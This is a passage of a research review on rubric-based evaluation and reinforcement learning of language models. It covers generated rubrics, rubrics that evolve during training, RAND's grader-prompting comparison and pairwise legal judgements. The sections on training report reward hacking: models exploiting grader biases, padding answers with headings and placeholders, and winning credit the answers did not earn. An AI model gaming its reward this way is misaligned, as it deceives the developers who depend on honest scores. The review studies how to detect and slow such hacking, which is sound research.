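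The method can't find a fault that its models don't classify as a fault. In the main experiment, the same Gemini model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the faults and made the repairs. If that model doesn't flag an assumed interest rate of 3% as a fault, no number of rounds will produce a criterion against it. Yang and colleagues did not test their method on RubricBench, where such cases are common.

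Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tested a similar method on RubricBench. Their system also generates bad answers that the rubric may fail to catch. It then writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer without access to the rubric lists what that answer still lacks. Finally, the system removes criteria that weak answers can meet. On four other benchmarks, these steps brought the rankings of answers closer to those from expert rubrics, raising the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.43. On RubricBench, accuracy was only 59.8%, even counting only pairs with a clear difference in score. This figure isn't strictly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues because the grader and the scoring differ, but it is far below the 85% reached with human criteria.

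Automatic repair can also make a rubric worse if it selects criteria only by how well they separate answers. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, chose revised criteria that distinguished between sample answers and got consistent verdicts from different graders, but 18% of the selected criteria did not fit the task. For example, if strong answers happened to have more headings than weak ones, a criterion about headings would look useful. When they filtered the candidates by meaning first, no invalid ones remained.

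### When an expert has to edit

Model-written criteria are good enough to detect a large drop in a model's quality, for instance after a change to its instructions. They also suit prompts that state their requirements explicitly and problems that the model writing the criteria can solve. Developers should still show the criteria-writing model some sample answers. They should also take a few dozen pairs of answers where the better one is known, and check that grading with the rubric identifies it more often than grading without one. The same check should be run on Google's service, which writes its tests before grading.

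An expert should edit model-written criteria if the best reply may be a question, a refusal or an explanation of why the task is impossible, because generated rubrics reversed the right verdict in these cases. An expert should also edit them if developers want to use the score as a target for improvement. Even Opus 5's criteria recovered only 11% of what physicians found missing, and criteria revised during training still need to be checked against an outside standard.

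Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that an expert review every model-written rubric. On HealthBench prompts, the answer rankings from their system's rubrics had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from physicians' rubrics, even though the system had seen answers written by physicians. They expect editing a draft to take much less time than writing a rubric from scratch, but they did not measure this.

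An expert with little time should probably write down the two or three things a good answer must have before reading the generated list. Two human criteria per prompt were enough to raise Gemini 3 Flash's score on RubricBench to 75%. Merely deleting bad items from a generated list doesn't add what the model left out. If experts have already written rubrics for similar prompts, a model can use them as examples. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that this made generated criteria closer to human ones and more useful for telling good answers from bad.

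## Criteria that change while a model is trained

A model's answers change during training, so criteria that separated good answers from bad ones at the start may later stop doing so. Several research groups therefore have a model revise the criteria as training goes on.

### From rubric scores to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and a program adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the final result. For an open-ended prompt, developers can use the rubric score as the reward.

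The experiments below mostly use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and a grader scores each one. The program then computes

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

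Suppose the stroke rubric is used to score a group of four answers. All four send the patient to emergency care (5 points), none names a stroke (3 points), and two tell the family to note the time when the symptoms began (2 points). The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The model learns to mention the time. The emergency care criterion is worth the most points but has no effect, because all four answers meet it. If one of the better answers also contained an invented statistic, training would reinforce that too.

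### How a static rubric wears out

As a model improves, more criteria become like the one about emergency care and no longer distinguish between its answers. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts by step 600. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that early in training, a rubric can instead be so strict that every answer scores badly.

Some of the remaining differences are noise. *RAR^2* (2026) found that more than 40% of the learning signals on HealthBench came from criteria on which the grader contradicted itself when it graded again.

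Training also rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may be less than the criterion requires. In tests described in *MetaRubric* (2026), an answer could keep its credit for a criterion after the researchers deleted the text that earned it. Models can also learn to add text that sways the grader without improving the answer.

Developers can repair some gaps before training, as RubricArmor does, but other faults appear only once the model starts to produce them.

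### OnlineRubrics, step by step

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, present OnlineRubrics, a method from the company Scale AI that adds criteria during training. It starts from a rubric that people have written for the prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. The current model and a comparison model both answer the prompt. The comparison model is either the original model before training or the model from the previous training step.
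2. Another model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers along with the existing rubric. For each pair, it lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive points. Its instructions require it to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers, and to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric.
3. A further call merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
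4. GPT-4.1 mini grades the current model's answers on the human criteria and the new ones together. The resulting rubric score is the reward.
5. The training program computes the advantages and updates the model. When the same prompt comes up again, the list of new criteria starts empty.

One chemistry prompt asks for an economical way to make a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a common laboratory chemical, and for the hazards involved. The human rubric has 20 criteria, with 51 positive points in total, but none covers isolating the finished product. When o3-mini compared the current model's answers with the original model's, it added a 2-point criterion for a "detailed product workup and purification strategy". Presumably one answer explained how to separate the product from the rest of the mixture, and the other stopped after the last reaction. This criterion remained after the merging,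 along with 12 other new ones worth 41 points, so the combined rubric has 94 positive points.

Suppose two answers both earn 30 points on the human rubric and 20 on the other new criteria, but only one describes the purification. On the human rubric, they tie at 30/51, or 59%. On the combined rubric, they score 52/94 and 50/94, or 55% and 53%. This small gap can matter a lot because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If the answers are otherwise equal, the 2 points determine which of them become more likely.

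Some of the other new criteria are less convincing. One gives 4 points for starting from glyoxal, which already earns 5 points on the human rubric. Another rewards including only the necessary steps, while others reward reaction monitoring, a cost analysis and advice on scaling up. The model-written criteria make up 46% of the available points, and no expert reviews them before they affect training.

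Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training update ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G depends on the model and not on the weights. The reason is that the reward can be wrong by at most the points that the missing criteria are worth. Each true criterion that o3-mini finds lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that the new criteria are true ones, and a bad criterion adds an error of its own.

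In one example from the paper, someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues treat as a merit the rubric overlooks. A criterion that rewarded this remark would reward a mistake, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

### What the new criteria gained

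Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Each prompt had a human-written rubric, with an average of about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. They tested the model on separate prompts, whose rubrics contained only human-written criteria and never changed.

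The table compares OnlineRubrics with other sources of reward. "Universal requirements" are a fixed list added to every human rubric. "Criteria from single answers" are new criteria that o3-mini wrote after reading one answer instead of a pair. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. All figures are percentages.

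| Reward during training | General prompts, human rubric | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Expert prompts, human rubric | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Overall grade from 1 to 10 | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written static rubric | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human static rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
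| Human rubric and universal requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric and criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Rezaei and colleagues report a gain of "up to 8%", which is the rise in AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to about 55%. After adjustment for length, the gain over the human static rubric shrinks to 2.4 or 3.5 points, so longer answers probably account for much of it. On the human rubrics for the test prompts, OnlineRubrics gained about 2 points. Criteria drawn from single answers did almost as well on those rubrics but much worse on AlpacaEval.

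GPT-4.1 mini graded both the training and test answers, so part of the 2 points could come from the model adapting to that grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, also compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. On expert prompts, the model trained on the human static rubric won 51.8% of these comparisons, and the two OnlineRubrics models won 61.0% and 56.5%. The new criteria therefore seem to have improved the answers, though by less than the headline figure.

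### SibylSense and its memory of criteria

OnlineRubrics writes new criteria for a prompt and then drops them. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, keep the useful ones. Their system starts from a few questions with answers that experts have approved, eight in most of the experiments. A model proposes criteria for each question, and a grader applies them to the expert's answer and to four answers by an ordinary model. Each criterion then gets a value:

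value = score of the expert's answer − average score of the model's answers

The value is 1 if only the expert's answer meets the criterion, and 0 if all the answers do. The system stores the criteria in memory by category. When it needs a rubric for a new question that has no expert answer, it shows the rubric writer the highest-value criteria from each category.

In medicine, the first criteria to reach high values were mostly about form, such as avoiding formatting marks or answering in a single paragraph. They separated the two kinds of answer well because of how the experts happened to write. Qian and colleagues had the same problem when they selected criteria only by how well each one separated answers.

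SibylSense trains a model on the rubrics it has so far. The trained model's answers meet the stored criteria, so those criteria lose their value. The system must then find something else that the expert's answer does better. One question was about a 69-year-old man who had been unable to speak properly for five hours because of a blocked artery in the brain. The expert recommended removing the clot mechanically and explained why a clot-dissolving drug was no longer suitable after five hours. The trained model gave plenty of clinical detail but did not make this comparison clear. The system added a criterion, with a value of 0.58, that the answer should contrast the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

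Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with different rubrics and had o4-mini compare each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. On medical questions, the model trained on the dataset's original rubrics won 49.6% of the comparisons, so training had not improved its answers by this measure. The model trained on rubrics from the memory won 56.0%, and the extra round with the trained adversary raised this to 60.6%. On summaries of government reports, the model won 48.9% with rubrics written from a few examples and 52.6% with rubrics from the memory, and the adversary added only 0.3 percentage points.

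A few expert answers can improve a reward, and an adversary can help a lot in one field and hardly at all in another. But o4-mini had access to the expert's answer when it compared the other two answers, so a model trained on criteria about the experts' style may have won some comparisons because its answers resembled the experts'. Xu and colleagues did not compare their system with OnlineRubrics.

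### Revising only what has worn out

A rubric that changes during training can do worse than a static one. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to write video scripts and adapted two earlier methods that revise rubrics during training. Both did slightly worse than the corresponding static rubrics, scoring 71.6 against 72.8 out of 100 and 70.4 against 72.0. One of the methods derives new criteria from differences between answers, much as OnlineRubrics does.

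Tian and colleagues suspect that such methods throw out criteria that are still useful. Their own method replaces a criterion only when all eight current scripts get full marks on it. For one ghost story, all eight scripts contained everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script scored zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

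Replacements like this one, which target a flaw in the current scripts, raised the average score by 3.8 points over static rubrics. Replacements that described a merit raised it by only 2.0. The rival methods might have done better if their inventors had run them, but the comparison with static rubrics is solid because Tian and colleagues averaged four training runs for each method.

### When a model starts to exploit its rubric

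Several experiments in 2026 tracked a model during training with two graders, a cheap one that supplied the reward and a stronger one whose scores were not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The scores from both graders rose at first. Around step 240, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the two scores were 44 points apart. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

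A grader whose scores are always too high by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because its scores would fall whenever the stronger grader's did. The late answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is further evidence that they had become worse.

Models start exploiting a grader's bias at different points in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader a known bias by adding a bonus for a superficial feature, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when good answers already tended to have the feature, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality.

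In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models every 25 training steps to check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader in medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the wrong verdicts, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state. Many of the criteria that o3-mini wrote for the glyoxal prompt have several parts, so they are prone to the first kind of error, and adding criteria does not make the grader more accurate.

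A better grader does not solve the whole problem either. After a model was trained with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the three stronger models compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. A plausible explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues is that about 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and only 9% were for being correct or for leaving something out. They did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

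### Slowing it down and noticing it

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut was rewarded every time. All answers in a group were still scored on the same criteria. Removing half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from Claude over steps 400 to 600 by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The scores still fell after their peak, but more slowly. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers made the medical result worse than doing nothing, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. Choosing new criteria mainly for their power to separate answers may carry the same risk.

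A developer can also stop training early, but can't tell from the training reward when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks while the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger graders' scores. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another warning sign. The share of rewards at or very near 0 and 1 grew before performance collapsed.

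### Training signal and proof of progress

A changing rubric can be a good training signal, but its scores can't show whether the model has improved. When Tian and colleagues replaced criteria that all eight scripts had met, the same scripts dropped from full marks on the old criteria to an average of 82% on the new ones. Scores from two stages of training therefore can't be compared if the criteria changed in between, just as two of Google's pass rates can't be compared if they come from different lists of tests.

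To show progress, developers need a fixed measure that is not used in training. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping general requirements such as factuality and safety constant and letting only the detailed criteria change. *EvoRubric* (2026) similarly uses a fixed set of initial criteria as the target for evaluation and adds others that evolve during training. When experts wrote the initial criteria, the model scored 44.6 on HealthBench with the evolving criteria and 41.8 without them.

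Keeping the criteria fixed is not enough if the grader used in training also scores the test. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model on a rubric made its answers cover more of the rubric's criteria but score lower on separate criteria written by physicians. A grader from the same family as the training grader measured a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of 8.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an outside grader, measured a gain of only 5.5 points and a loss of 28.1. Rubric-based graders can also favour worse answers, so the test should include some comparisons without a rubric.

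Ideally, people would make those comparisons. The declines described above are all in scores that models gave, even where physicians wrote the criteria, so they are only indirect evidence that human ratings fall as rubric scores rise. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that test covered verdicts on single criteria, not overall preferences.

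At the end of training, Tian and colleagues had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model had written each script. A majority preferred the script from the model trained with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained with a static rubric in 13, with no clear majority in the other 9. This is good evidence that changing the criteria helped, but the students did not rate scripts from earlier in training, so it can't show whether either model had been better then.

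## RAND's comparison of five ways to prompt a grader

A good rubric can still produce poor scores if the grader has trouble applying it. The grader can read the whole rubric and give one score, or it can judge each part separately and let a program calculate the total. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of prompting a grader and concluded that the simplest should be the default.

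### What the grader receives

With a *single rubric*, the grader gets the task, the answer and a description of each possible score in one prompt, and returns one number. For student essays, the descriptions come word for word from the human graders' rubric, where a 4 means "adequate mastery" with lapses in quality and a 6 means "clear and consistent mastery".

In *metaprompting*, another model rewrites the rubric before grading. The rewritten essay rubric tells the grader it is "Dr. Elena Vargas", an assessment specialist, and has it rate five dimensions, such as evidence and grammar, from 1 to 6. A set of rules then turns the five ratings into one score, but the rules don't cover every essay. A score of 4 or more requires at least a 4 on each of the first three dimensions, a score of 3 requires a 2 on at least one dimension, and the lower scores require a 1 on at least one dimension or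 a serious fault such as being off topic. An essay with no serious fault that is rated 3 on all five dimensions therefore fits none of the rules.

The *list of items* suits rubrics that are already lists. The grader gets each required item in a separate call and answers 1 or 0. A program adds up the points. If a biology question has 12 required items, the grader reads the answer 12 times.

*Criteria decomposition* is for rubrics that describe quality in general terms. A model splits the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale, and an optimiser chooses their weights to minimise the error on a set of synthetic answers. The published tree for essays has four subcriteria: point of view (28% of the score), evidence (15%), structure (49%) and language (8%). An essay with ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 4 would get

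0.28 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.49 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 3.8

In the tree, the model also replaced the rubric's requirement for examples, reasons and other evidence with one for evidence "from source texts". Dev and colleagues had told their human graders that the essays did not need to refer to any source text. The tree still passed a human review without changes.

The fifth method uses *DSPy*, a software framework that tries variations of a prompt and keeps those with the lowest error, again on synthetic answers. The published essay prompt contains a short general instruction and four essays with their scores. The prompt sets a scale of 1 to 4 points, although the real scale goes up to 6.

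### Four sets of expert scores

| Dataset | What the grader scores | Experts' score | Baseline grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school students | 1 to 6, from two or three graders | Prometheus 2 |
| BioTAQ | A small model's answers to 48 questions on biology techniques | One point for each of 1 to 22 items, averaged over three biologists | None |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence | 0 to 6, from one biologist | GPT-4.1 nano |
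| HarmBench | 596 responses to harmful requests | 0 to 3, the number of people out of three who judged that the model had complied | Prometheus 1 |

Prometheus is a family of open models trained specifically for grading. Dev and colleagues tested the five methods with Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. All five models are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

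To compare datasets with different scales, the researchers used the *normalised mean absolute error*:

error = average distance between the grader's and the experts' scores / width of the scale

For example, if a grader is off by 0, 1 and 2 points on three attempts scored from 0 to 6, its average distance is 1 point and its error is 1/6, or 0.17.

### Results by method

The next table gives the average error of the five models. Lower is better, and a dash means Dev and colleagues did not run that combination.

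| Method | Essays | Biology questions | DNA orders | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.454 |
| List of items | – | 0.146 | 0.092 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | – | – | 0.257 |
| DSPy | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.205 |

The single rubric did best on three of the four datasets. On the biology questions, the list of items had a lower average error because it helped the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. There were only 48 questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

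Some of the worst results look more like malfunctions than poor judgement. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. Four models are unlikely to do equally badly unless they give almost every response the same score. With DSPy on the DNA orders, four models again had identical errors. Dev and colleagues blame noise in the rewritten rubrics and overfitting to the synthetic answers, but a prompt that stopped working would explain these figures better. The results show that automatic rewriting can fail badly, but they are little evidence of whether a more detailed rubric is worse in principle.

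Criteria decomposition barely changed GPT-4.1's error on essays, which went from 0.134 to 0.136. On HarmBench the average error more than doubled, and the scale may be partly responsible. The experts' score is a count of votes, so a response that plainly complies gets a 3. The HarmBench tree has nine subcriteria, and a harmful response rarely gets top marks on all of them. If its subcriteria scores average 2.5, the error is 0.17 even though the grader correctly judged that the model complied.

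The scale also affects the biology results, where one wrong verdict is an error of 1 on a question with a single required item but only 0.05 on a question with 20. This is probably part of the reason the list method's error fell as the lists got longer.

### What the 9 to 25 points compare

Dev and colleagues report as their main finding that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baseline graders used the same rubric. The reductions therefore measure the advantage of a stronger model over a weaker one, and a different choice of baseline would have changed them. The 25-point reduction comes from HarmBench, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098 and Prometheus 1 had 0.346. The 9-point reduction comes from the DNA orders, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038 and GPT-4.1 nano had 0.129.

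The evidence about prompting comes from the differences between the table's rows, which are mostly smaller. Dev and colleagues tested each method for statistical significance against the baselines, but not against the other methods. Their advice to start with a single rubric is still sensible, since none of the more elaborate methods was reliably better.

RAND's researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, they found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that samples of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on essays and 8 points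 on biology, and they call the comparison a small, preliminary pilot.

The difference in cost is much clearer. A human assistant needed five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for 19 cents. At crowdsourcing rates, people would still cost about 400 times as much as the model. The estimate leaves out the cost of the expert scores that a developer needs to check the grader.

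### Legal answers, where splitting seemed to win

An earlier study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, presented DeCE, a method that the company Thomson Reuters developed for legal questions. Attorneys had written a model answer to each of 224 questions and separated the information that any answer must contain from material that is merely helpful. DeCE produces two scores:

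- For *recall*, a model turns the required information into criteria, and the grader decides which of them the answer meets. Recall is the share it meets.
- For *precision*, a model breaks the answer into separate claims, and the grader decides which of them the attorneys' answer supports. Precision is the share it supports.

Yu and colleagues combine the two into an F2 score, which gives more weight to recall:

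F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

An answer with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.72. With the two values swapped, it scores 0.45.

DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of legal experts. When the same grader model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each answer a single score from 0 to 4, the correlation was 0.35. But the experts in this comparison had judged recall and precision separately, as DeCE does. Yu and colleagues also had experts give overall scores from 0 to 4, and an appendix compares both methods with those scores.

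| Grader's method | Correlation with experts' F2 scores | Correlation with experts' overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Single score | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method agreed best with experts who had graded in the same way. The two columns come from different samples, one with 100 answers by five models and the other with GPT-4o's answers to the full set of questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. Only one expert graded each answer, so it is unknown how well experts would have agreed with one another.

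DeCE's advantage over two older methods, G-Eval and GPTScore, came from having a list of what each answer had to contain, so the matching format can't explain all of its success. The older methods also scored precision and recall separately, but without a list of criteria for each question, and their F2 scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.42 and 0.48. GPTScore's correlation equaled DeCE's for precision, at 0.69, but for recall it was 0.56, compared with 0.80 for DeCE.

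Experts also found the list good. They reviewed all 979 criteria, accepted 87% unchanged and rejected fewer than 1%. One criterion required one of two named court cases, and the experts changed it to accept any other relevant case as well. DeCE's model only had to extract the requirements from an attorney's answer, whereas the models on RubricBench had only the prompt to work from and missed much of what experts considered essential.

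The precision score is less dependable because an answer loses points for relying on a valid case the attorneys did not mention. This may be one reason even the strongest models had a median precision of only about 0.42.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested more directly what a grader should split. The grader had to decide whether a reference answer supported another answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left something out counted as partly supported.

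Suppose the question is when London hosted the Summer Olympics, the reference lists 1908, 1948 and 2012, and the answer gives only the first two dates. A grader that splits the answer into claims finds both claims correct and may call the answer fully supported. A grader that splits the reference instead checks the answer for all three dates and finds that one is missing.

On questions of this kind, GPT-4.1 gave the right label in 56.5% of cases when it split the answer, 72.0% when it judged the answer as a whole and 93.3% when it split the reference. Doing both in one call was right in only 80.3%. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more text than judging the answer as a whole. The methods ranked in the same order with the other models. When the task was to catch common misconceptions rather than omissions, splitting the answer worked as well as judging it as a whole, or slightly better.

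Zhang created the incomplete answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half, so a grader that split the reference was doing almost exactly what was needed to match the labels. Splitting the answer did better than judging it as a whole on 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness.

### When to split a rubric

Zhang's result helps to reconcile the other two. DeCE takes its criteria from a list of required information, and each BioTAQ question comes with a list of items from biologists. In both cases the parts exist before grading starts, and the experts' score may be just the number of parts present. The experts who graded the essays gave each one an overall score that no list of parts adds up to. Criteria decomposition therefore requires inventing both the parts and their weights, and at least one part of RAND's essay tree was wrong.

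Splitting is therefore most likely to help when an expert has already listed what a good answer should contain, especially if the list is long or the grader is weak. It is less likely to help when grading persuasiveness, style or overall quality. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) similarly reports that checklists do not always improve grading, and that even unhelpful items often resembled ones people had written.

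A grader can judge criteria separately within a single call. DeCE's grader receives all the criteria for an answer at once and returns a list of verdicts, so its results are not evidence for Rao and Callison-Burch's approach of one criterion per call. Separate calls may prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but RAND's larger models did no better with them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three newer graders both ways on nine datasets and reached the same main conclusions. It also notes that the cost of separate calls rises much less than in proportion to their number.

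Splitting can show where a model or a grader fails, even when it doesn't make the total more accurate. In Yu and colleagues' study, a Llama model with extra legal training got far fewer top overall scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeCE showed that the Llama model's claims were more often supported and that its weakness was leaving things out. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the grader recognised 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those too wordy, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

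A developer can settle the question for a particular task by having the grader score a few dozen expert-graded answers both ways. The experts should grade in the form that the final decision will use. If they fill in a checklist, the test will tend to favour a grader that does the same, even if users care more about the answer as a whole.

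## Lawyers' rubric scores against their pairwise choices

Experts can also say which of two answers is better without scoring either. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks both with rubrics and in pairs. Neither method could serve as the standard for the other, so the researchers had a model write the answers at three levels of quality, which set the correct order in advance.

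### Three answers, two methods

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a test set from the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement, and nuance) and set them all to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 answers per task and level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

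The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. On one task they scored all three with the rubric, and on the next they compared the three possible pairs and had to pick a winner each time. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

To turn the rubric scores into a ranking, the researchers averaged them for each level of a task. For the pairwise choices they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength such that

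chance that A beats B = e^(strength of A) / (e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

and fits the strengths to the lawyers' choices. If A has a strength of 1 and B of 0, A wins 73% of the time. This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a rival answer in place of a test question.

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and the intended order. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the ranking matches the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

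| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row compares the rubric scores of two answers at a time and counts a tie as half. Both differences in accuracy are statistically significant.

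Three answers need either three rubric scores or three pairwise comparisons, so comparing them took less than half the time. The saving would shrink with more answers. Ten answers need ten rubric scores but form 45 pairs, and at these speeds comparing every pair would take longer than scoring. An evaluator can skip many of the pairs, but the results would be somewhat less precise.

### One lawyer and seventeen

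The methods are 13 percentage points apart on single judgements but 0.76 apart on rank correlation, mainly because the rank correlation pools many lawyers' judgements. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 pairwise choices on average. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if the chance is 54.2%. The actual results were similar, with the pooled pairwise choices putting 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order and the average rubric scores 57%.

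The difference in scales between the two measures widens the gap further. Guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly but has a rank correlation of 0, so a method that orders 57% of pairs correctly is only slightly better than guessing.

Pooling can also make absolute grades more reliable. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors in the United States graded essays without a common guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. But as Yang and colleagues point out, more rubric scores only bring the average closer to whatever the rubric rewards. Adding lawyers won't correct the ranking if the rubric rewards a different order from the intended one.

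When one lawyer compares two memos, the relevant figure is 66.9%, so the lawyer will choose the memo from the lower level about one time in three. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels of a task agreed only 55.3% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each chose independently with 66.9% accuracy.

### Why the rubrics separated the answers so poorly

Most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. Two answers from different levels got the same points on a single positive criterion about 75% of the time. Even between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so these ties were not caused by every answer scoring near the maximum. Removing the negative points made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

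The rubrics had a different purpose, which was to check whether an answer does what the task requires. A strong model may do that about equally well at all three settings. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of those criteria concerned one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. The rubrics may therefore have given little weight to judgement or nuance. Criteria written for all six qualities might have done better, but the experiment did not include any.

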